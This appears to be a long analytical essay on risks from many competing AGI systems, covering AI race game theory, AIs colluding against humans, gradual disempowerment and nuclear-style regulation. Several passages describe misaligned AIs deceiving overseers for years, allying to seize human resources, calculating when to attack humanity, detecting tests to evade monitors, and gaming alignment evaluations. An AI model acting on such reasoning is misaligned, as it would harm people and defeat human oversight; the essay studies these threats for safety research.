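A coalition is much less useful against an attack that one system can carry out alone. If a single misaligned AI could release a deadly engineered virus, every system would have to be safe, or at least the safe ones would have to catch the attempt in time. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* considers nearly the reverse of the original thought experiment, with nine laboratories building safe AGIs and one building an unsafe AGI. The nine safe systems might lead people to assume that the safety problem was solved, while the tenth deceived them for years. In the essay's example, Russia hurriedly builds an AI that seems trustworthy, gives it more and more control over government, and ends up as a nuclear-armed state run by a hostile machine. The essay concludes that the only defence would probably be other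 AI systems.

If each of 20 independent systems has a 90% chance of being safe, there is an 88% chance that at least one is unsafe. Adding more systems makes it more likely that people have an ally, but also that they have an enemy. Which effect matters more depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend.

The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent. If all 20 came from the same training method and shared its flaws, they might all be aligned or all be misaligned. The chance of having at least one ally would then fall from 88% to 10%, though in that 10% of cases all 20 systems would be allies.

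Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long conflict among AIs, and that a single ruler might be safer if that risk were high enough. Most of their paper is about whether a balance would arise at all, since the first AGI might disable the others before they could defend themselves.

### A peace that leaves people out

The most serious objection is that even if the AIs keep the peace, they might do so at our expense. In an online discussion about how well AIs might cooperate, one commenter compared humanity with the peoples that Europe colonised. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagined a Native American prophet who advised registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the European balance of power, which would have been disastrous advice.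 The AIs might likewise compete fiercely, or even fight, and still exclude us from any deal they reached.

Whether this comparison applies depends on what made the European deals possible. The colonial powers were usually much stronger than the peoples they conquered, and they could gain more by taking new land than by fighting each other over it. They also had ways to negotiate, such as the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African ruler present.

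The same conditions could exist among advanced AIs. Suppose two AIs together hold resources worth 100, and people hold another 100 that they cannot defend. If the AIs fight each other, they lose 20. If they join forces to take what people have and use up 10 doing so, they gain 90 to share. The same calculation gives the AIs a reason to keep peace with each other and to ally against people.

People could not count on their bargaining power to prevent this. Goldstein limits his use of Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human levels of power, because much more powerful AIs might not negotiate with humans, just as humans don't negotiate with ants. If an AI had a 99% chance of defeating humanity, and would lose only a thousandth of the prize's value by fighting, it would never give up more than 1.1% of the prize for peace.

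AIs may also be better at keeping promises to each other than to people. Two rival AIs might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of both their goals. If that worked, neither would need to fear that a stronger rival would later break the agreement. People have no code to inspect and can't merge their goals into a successor in the same way. So the ability that would best prevent war among AIs would also help them combine against everyone else.

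The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ends one of its two storylines with such a deal. The leading American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, negotiate what people take to be a peace treaty and design a new AI to enforce it. The new AI actually serves a compromise between the two systems' goals. People celebrate the end of the arms race, and the AI later kills almost everyone. The scenario is fiction and can't establish how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates how people could mistake a deal between AI systems for a success until it was too late to respond.

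AIs that are real rivals may find it harder to conspire against humanity. They would face the same problems of bluffing and broken promises as in any other agreement, and one of them could betray the others by warning people. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they have trouble joining forces. But AIs that can't cooperate against people may also be worse at avoiding wars with each other.

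### Trade, legal rights and property

A more optimistic reply is that AIs may have no reason to harm people. One forum essay points out that most species in nature ignore or avoid each other, and some help each other. People avoid jellyfish, ignore most plankton, and protect bees because they need them to pollinate crops. An AI could treat people in any of these ways. But the essay acknowledges that indifference can be deadly when interests collide, as it has been for many rainforest species. An AI that wanted the land under a city could harm its residents as logging companies harm those species.

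Trade would give AIs a reason to keep people around. In an article with the legal scholar Peter Salib, Goldstein argues that people and misaligned AGIs would otherwise be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. People would want to switch off a dangerous AI, and the AI would want to stop them first. To make people safer, Goldstein and Salib propose giving AIs certain legal rights.

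Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed would do little. They recommend giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which companies already have. An AI with these rights could make many small deals with people, each with little at risk. Over time, the expected gains from further deals could exceed anything either side could win by fighting.

In the bargaining example, if peaceful trade is worth another 20 to each side and war would end it, each side would lose 30 instead of 10 by fighting. The bargaining range then widens from 40–60 to 20–80, which leaves much more room for misjudgement. Trade wouldn't remove the problem of shifting power, though, because a side that grew stronger could still demand better terms later.

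It is also uncertain how long people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might be able to run a robot that maintains its servers better than any human could. But if the AI is short of computing power, it may prefer to use its chips to look for primes and pay people for the maintenance, perhaps with a vaccine that takes little computing power to design.

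Critics answer that workers are scarce in ordinary economics, but AIs can be copied. If more chips are cheap to make, the prime-hunting AI can run another copy of itself. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people's wages will cover the cost of food, especially if AIs are bidding for the same land and energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that there are no guarantees, but they expect useful trade to last longer than most people assume, and a small share of a vastly richer economy could still make people wealthy by today's standards.

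That hope depends on AIs continuing to respect human property once they no longer need human workers. The existence of rivals might help, because an AI that joined others in robbing humanity would then have to live among partners who had just shown that they break agreements when it benefits them. If it had property of its own, it might prefer a legal system that protected everyone's.

But the colonial powers often respected each other's property while taking other people's, and AIs could easily make a similar distinction between themselves and humans. This would be harder while AI and human property were closely mixed, with the same courts enforcing contracts between them and people owning large parts of the companies that AIs depended on. Rival AIs that attacked our property claims would then damage their own. This protection would weaken if AIs came to own most things and traded mainly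 with each other.

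## The case that competition among unsafe systems makes catastrophe likely

Competition may make AGI systems more dangerous before they ever interact, because it begins when developers are deciding how much testing to do. Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake partly because they feared comparison with competitors' cars. Pessimists expect AGI developers to make similar choices with far more at stake, and expect rivalry among the resulting systems to add to the danger. People who hope for a balance among rival AGIs mostly take the systems as they are and consider only how they would treat one another.

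### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

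A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at:

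s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both take full precautions. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the race would end in disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity among the five would cut that to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

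| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by taking extra risks. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. This is a problem for deterrence schemes that rely on inspections, because inspectors would tell each side how close the other was. However, using a later model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it is safer for states to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, except where a small lead makes victory very likely.

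*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state either waits or deploys some version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so deploying it gives the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn to deploy the same version more safely, but its rival may win first.

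The most dangerous competitor in this model can be a state that is only somewhat behind. A state with little hope gives up, and one that is level with its rival can often choose a safer version. But a state that is somewhat behind will gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing and already has something that might work. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before the other state causes a disaster.

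Small safety improvements can also backfire. In one of their examples, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can both hold back until they know more. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a large enough improvement would still help. Minimal safety measures could have this effect if they made a developer just confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

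Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer deploys its technology. Each decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown limit it causes a catastrophe for everyone. A developer that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the developer that most wants to win. If a slight advantage is decisive enough, they abandon all restraint, even if each cares far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

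Polborn's historical example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued when physicists calculated a slightly lower risk. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. Designers did make such a mistake with an early hydrogen bomb, which was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

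### Whether more rivals mean more danger

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that extra teams usually add danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Polborn, by contrast, finds that danger is greatest with two rivals and that further rivals make everyone more careful. Stafford and colleagues have no general result, but suspect that more racers would add risk because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

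Armstrong and Polborn disagree mainly because they assume different things about whose carelessness can cause harm. In Armstrong's race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning counts only a fifth of the risk it adds. In Polborn's contest, a developer that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins. Each extra rival also makes a small step less likely to change who wins, so a developer has less to gain from taking it but still faces most of the danger.

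We can check this by changing only that assumption in one of Polborn's examples. Winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, and a system 10% stronger than a rival's is about 17 times as likely to win. The right-hand column recalculates the risk of catastrophe as if only the winner's system mattered:

| Developers | Least careful system sets the risk (Polborn) | Only the winner's system matters |
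|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 32% | 69% |
| 10 | 21% | 71% |

Polborn's assumption suits a world of many AGIs better, since a careless system could do great harm there without first defeating its rivals. But Polborn also assumes that all the systems share the same hidden limit. If they are equally reckless, they are either all safe or all unsafe, so adding a developer doesn't raise the chance of failure. If each system instead had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10% with two systems and 23% with five. The total risk could then rise with the number of developers even if each became somewhat more careful.

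Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds this pattern in a model of AI laboratories. When each lab adds a fixed hazard, the labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into making AI more capable as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. If the total hazard stays the same regardless of the number of labs, each lab races harder because it counts a smaller part of the harm. Polborn's result is therefore weak support for a world of many AGIs, even though he describes that world more realistically.

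### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any agreement to stop would collapse, holds only when the risk of losing control of the AI is low. In its model, each of two sides either builds superintelligence or doesn't, and whichever builds it first may lose control of it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side gains by building while the other has stopped only when the risk is below 10%.

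Above that point, the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but will race if it doesn't.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how bad a disaster would be. Two equal labs can each be careful, with a 1% risk of disaster if they win, or hasty, with a 10% risk. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −L to both labs.

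A hasty lab facing a careful one wins safely 72% of the time (80% of 90%). The total risk of disaster is 8.2%, made up of 8% from its own possible win and 0.2% from its rival's. The same reasoning gives the average result for a lab in each case:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 0.495 − 0.010L | 0.198 − 0.082L |
| **Lab is hasty** | 0.720 − 0.082L | 0.450 − 0.100L |

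If L is below about 3.1, each lab does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both labs would still be better off if both were careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 14, each lab does better by being careful, even if its rival rushes. Between 3.1 and 14, each lab does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

The trust this takes depends heavily on L. At L = 4, a lab should be careful only if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will be. The threshold falls to about 55% at L = 5 and 13% at L = 10. Mistrust matters more when speed is more likely to decide the winner. If a hasty lab beat a careful one 95% of the time, each lab would copy the other for any L from about 4 to 89.

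The essay is therefore right that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on what each lab thinks it could lose. For human extinction, L should be very large, because the lab's owners would die too. For an accident that kills strangers, the owners usually lose no more than the company is worth, so L may be around 1, and rushing is then the better choice for the lab. Competition could thus encourage the isolated accidents that the nuclear comparison predicts, even among labs that fear extinction.

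Labs also have to recognise the danger. If both believed that haste raised the risk to only 2%, rather than 10%, haste would be the better choice against a careful rival as long as L was below about 36. Overconfident labs could therefore end up in a prisoner's dilemma by mistake.

Other recent models support the view that higher stakes make restraint possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The companies may pause when they get too far ahead of safety research, but if the risk is low enough, permanent racing can be the only outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a country that races wins. Its formulas imply that if the countries are equally matched, racing against a country that has stopped is justified only if a safe defeat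 would be more than 30% as bad as a catastrophe, even when racing guarantees victory.

Governments may well see defeat that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

Even labs that would all prefer to slow down may achieve little by acting separately. In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A shared limit on their research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are weak evidence about the actual risk.

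The differences between policies are more informative. If every lab kept racing but raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, since its rivals would only partly slow down.

Race models simplify a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it assumes two equal players, although the real race may include private companies and smaller states. More importantly, these models assume that careless AI can cause a disaster and calculate how competition changes the odds. They don't explain how the disaster would happen.

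### One system outgrows the rest

Karl von Wendt doubts that a world of many AGIs would be stable, because some could outgrow others. In the discussion of *We've got the [molecular?] problem*, his post about the Altman interview, one commenter liked the idea of filling the world with AIs and counter-AIs so that no single one could easily take over, calling it a flimsy defence but perhaps better than none. Von Wendt replied that this makes sense only while the AIs remain roughly equal.

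He expects every AGI to seek power and improve itself, because both would help with almost any goal. The AGIs would compete as Google and Microsoft do, but much faster and more fiercely. They are very unlikely to grow at the same rate, so one will soon outpace the others. Once it is as far ahead of its nearest rival as people are of gorillas, the rivals can no longer restrain it.

If growth compounds, a small difference in growth rate becomes a large gap in resources. Suppose two systems start out equal, and one doubles its resources every six months while the other takes eight months. After four years the faster one has four times its rival's resources, and after eight years it has sixteen times as much.

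The best objection is that following is usually easier than leading. Competitors can copy published methods, hire a rival's staff and learn from its products, which helps explain why open-weight models have stayed within a year of the leaders. If progress is steady and the lag stays the same length, the leader's advantage stays constant too.

But a constant lag becomes much more serious if progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, AI research speeds itself up so much that the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. A lab following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Whether this lead is enough to overpower everyone else depends on how quickly the leader could turn better research into control over physical things such as factories and weapons, a step that people and rival systems may still be able to stop. The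 winner-takes-all argument is therefore strong if AI automates AI research and quickly gains practical power, and much weaker if either is slow.

This route leads to existential catastrophe only if the winning system is misaligned, because if it obeyed its owners, some people would still control the future. The race makes a misaligned winner more likely. In the two-lab illustration, if one lab is careful and the other hasty, the more dangerous system wins four times out of five.

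### Rivals strike early

Misaligned AGIs might also attack before they are ready, for fear that their rivals will become more powerful. Suppose several AGIs each want to use all the world's resources for something different. At most one can get everything it wants. New AGIs keep arriving, some of them updated versions of existing ones with slightly different goals. An AGI that waits gets stronger, but it also faces more competitors, and its own developer may replace it.

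Let P be an AGI's chance of defeating humanity, and let N be the number of comparable AGIs, including itself. If each AGI is equally likely to win the fight that follows, its chance of ending up in control is P/N.

Suppose P is 2% today and doubles every year, and N is five. An AGI that attacks now has a 0.4% chance of final victory. If the number of AGIs triples within a year, waiting reduces that chance to about 0.27%, so attacking now is better even though the odds are very low. If the number grows by only 50%, waiting raises the chance to about 0.53%. An AGI therefore has the most reason to attack early if it improves slowly while the number of newer systems grows quickly.

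Most such attacks would fail and serve as warning shots, which supports the comparison with nuclear power. AGIs might also expose each other's plots to win people's trust and remove a rival.

But people would have to survive every attempt. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attacks would succeed is 63%. That figure would be lower if people improved their defences after each failure, and higher if AGIs learned from each other's failures. An AGI might also deliberately cause a moderate disaster to frighten people into delaying new systems while it prepared a larger attack.

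This argument is weakest in its assumption about goals. An AGI that wants to keep one port running has no reason to fear another that translates novels, and neither gains from conquering the world. Even AGIs with conflicting goals could often do better by sharing resources than by fighting, as the bargaining model shows.

A defender of this argument could reply that a few systems with unlimited ambitions would be enough to threaten the rest. Bargains would also be hard to maintain if each new system changed the balance of power. These are reasons to think early attacks are possible, but they are far from enough to conclude that AGIs would normally attack early.

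States could strike early even if their AIs were perfectly loyal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. The retaliation is automatic in one version, while in another people decide to retaliate based on the same false report. Stafford and colleagues similarly warn that if an AI could locate a country's nuclear weapons, that country might launch them in a crisis while it still could.

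Slowing these systems down would give people time to check, and Critch agrees that a slower war would leave more chances to make peace. But both sides would have to accept the delay, because a country that waits for confirmation may fear losing its weapons to a rival that doesn't. This version of the danger requires hostile states and a faulty machine, but not misaligned AI.

### Competition moves power away from people

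In Critch's main story, the AI systems never attack anyone. Competition gradually leads companies to hand over their decisions:

1. Companies buy AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that refuse fall behind.
2. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for people to follow.
3. Regulators lose track. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove any harm in court, and countries with strict rules lose business to more permissive ones.
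4. People finally realise that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then they depend on them for daily needs and can't shut them down.
5. Industry uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch tells this story in several ways. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate to keep up with the new companies. Each version ends the same way, because whenever one company or government holds back, another takes its place. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off and it hardly matters who is in front. Making one AI safe or shutting down one company might therefore change very little.

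Dan Hendrycks, who also proposed the sabotage-based deterrence plan, has described a similar pressure as natural selection. Companies and armies keep and copy the AIs that help them compete, and these may be the best at deceiving people, gaining influence and replacing workers, even if nobody wants this result. Polborn cites an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which AIs that steer production towards machines have an evolutionary advantage. If people can't see clearly what the AIs are doing, the only stable result of competition in that model is catastrophic.

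*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. People have some influence over institutions because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. AI could weaken this influence in several areas at once by doing most of the work, producing most of what people read and watch, and running an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on public participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through ordinary incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI.

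Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these stories include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could stop the decline. For example, people who are losing their jobs and political influence can organise, protest and change the law. A reader of Critch's essay doubted that the economy is efficient enough for the story to happen, since large companies can survive for years without adopting the best methods, and customers may rebel. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* adds that no such competition is known to have ended in existential catastrophe, and that AI might also help people coordinate.

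People are likely to resist, but resistance will work only while they still have leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and would lose much of their force if employers stopped needing them. In the version of Critch's story where banks keep up, governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. Jedlička also expects major social conflict, which might redirect AI development but would hardly be peaceful. Resistance therefore makes a quiet, steady loss of control less likely, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict.

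Another objection is that the AIs in Critch's story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, even though none of them plans an attack, because the companies' real aims are opaque and drift away from human welfare. An AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would have no reason to let them suffocate. It could compete just as hard as any other AI and then spend the profits on whatever the shareholders wanted.

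Faithful AIs could still cause structural harm, as in the power grid example. AI Impacts adds that AI might find pesticides that work better but cause harm that is harder to trace to the company, and that competition could then force every producer to use them.

It is less clear that loyal AIs could cause an existential catastrophe, because their owners could agree on a rule and order the AIs to follow it. That agreement would be much harder to reach if the owners were rival states, or if they had come to rely on the AIs for information. Testing each system before release would not solve this problem, since each could pass by doing exactly what its owner asked.

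## The case that AI needs the strict rules nuclear power has

If competition leads developers to take too few precautions, a rule that binds all of them might help. Nuclear power has such rules, and people who want similar rules for AI think those rules are the main reason reactor disasters are rare. So they can accept the comparison with nuclear power and still conclude that AI needs strict rules.

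### Insiders and scholars who want nuclear-style rules

David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. To keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster, he wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving its live monitoring of models.

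Robinson also named two problems that reactor engineers don't have. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (Newtalk, 2026), he wrote that the industry cannot yet clearly define alignment, and that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave differently after release.

*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Bhardwaj for Live Science, calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another. If one company deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take that as permission. Bhardwaj thinks the companies should regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, though he still calls government rules essential. Reactor owners did found effective industry bodies after accidents, but governments could already close their plants. The success of those bodies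 is therefore weak evidence that AI companies could manage without a regulator.

Of the four industries they examine in *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI (the most capable models). They compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI. They also warn that rules can fail. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear institutions followed formal safety procedures while ignoring inconvenient facts, which researchers have called "strategic overlooking". Kierans and colleagues fear the same could happen at AI companies that use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where regulators cannot see them.

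### Why AI may be harder to control than a reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI draw a more pessimistic argument from nuclear reactors in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say reactors are hard to make safe because the processes inside are very fast, amplify themselves, leave little margin for error and have many complications. They expect advanced AI to have all four problems.

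A chain reaction shows how the first three combine. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Let k be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. If a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and k is 1.001, the reactor's power grows about 22,000-fold in one second.

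Operators can control a reactor only because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds later than the rest. Power holds steady when k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, equals 1. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so it grows slowly. At k = 1.001, power rises by about 1.5% a second, which leaves operators time to react. A runaway reaction becomes possible once k passes about 1.0065, less than one percent above its value in steady operation.

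Reactor designers can calculate that limit, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system will do, because they train it rather than design its inner workings. Engineers could also study reactor accidents and improve the next design, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive a failure with superintelligence. They therefore want governments to stop its development everywhere, which goes well beyond licensing.

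Their argument is strongest on the missing theory. It is less certain that AI has a sharp limit like a reactor's. If AI speeds up AI research only gradually, developers may have time to notice and slow down, but they would still have to recognise the danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's evidence on this in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

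### Permission and the burden of proof

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can run a reactor. If the company cannot show that the plant will be adequately safe, it may not operate it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to assess nuclear plants, says that certifying one takes thousands of documents, DailyAI reports.

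The United States has no real counterpart for frontier AI to the strict rules on nuclear power. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House later announced its framework for evaluating these models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026).

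In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article describes the result as licensing in practice. But an AI developer doesn't know exactly what would satisfy the officials who can intervene, whereas a reactor applicant can read the standards it has to meet.

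Early access to finished models also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the government had any release to examine. A reactor owner, by contrast, needs permission before starting the first chain reaction.

AI companies do sometimes hold models back. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model in the autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI chose the tests and could have released the model anyway. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic complains that Anthropic has dropped its promise to voluntarily slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The critic adds that a bill Anthropic drafted would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Such a law would put the burden of proof mainly on the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario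 Amodei, defends the policy change as necessary flexibility and points to costly precautions the company has taken, such as strict biological safeguards.

### Layers that fail separately

Reactor designers place several barriers between the radioactive material and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel pressure system surrounds the tubes, and in most designs a strong containment building surrounds both. Separate emergency systems cool the fuel if the normal ones fail.

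Such layers work well only if they fail independently. If three independent barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables all three, the total risk rises about a thousandfold, to slightly more than 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the risk then comes from the flood, which is a common-cause failure, so making each barrier stronger against other problems would barely help.

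Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar layered argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company has missed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. But these layers may not be independent. A model that can detect when it is being observed might behave well in tests and also be able to avoid the monitors.

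Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for thinking the risk was low was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. Developers remove this protection as they make their models more capable.

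Reactor rules also limit how long a plant can run with a safety barrier out of service. If one of a plant's two sets of emergency cooling equipment breaks down, a typical American licence gives the operator 72 hours to fix it before the reactor has to shut down. Anthropic ran its contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such gaps may be common. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often used models internally without safeguards.

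### Numbers for acceptable risk

The NRC's benchmarks are no more than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years. Engineers estimate these rates by tracing how an accident could develop. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and nobody restores power in time in 1 of 10 such cases. This sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up all the sequences they can identify and compare the total with the benchmark.

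AI developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Nobody outside the company can tell from those ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

There are good reasons to avoid numbers. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to game them. A precise figure based on such tests would be misleading.

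Even if the risk from AI could be estimated reliably, the nuclear benchmark for core damage would be too lenient. Core damage is usually survivable, and a containment building may keep most of the radioactive material inside. If 20 AI developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk over 50 years would be about 10%. A world with many rival AGIs would need a much stricter limit on the combined risk from all of them.

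### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. They are government employees who work at the plant every day and can go almost anywhere in it. If they find a serious problem, the NRC can order the reactor to shut down. Operators must also notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

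AI companies have begun to copy part of this. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September also promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. But Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

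METR's first results show both the value and the limits of such access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) presents the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable in a race, and reactor inspectors also keep some information confidential. However, they work for a regulator that can act on information the public never sees, while METR can only publish what is left after Anthropic's removals.

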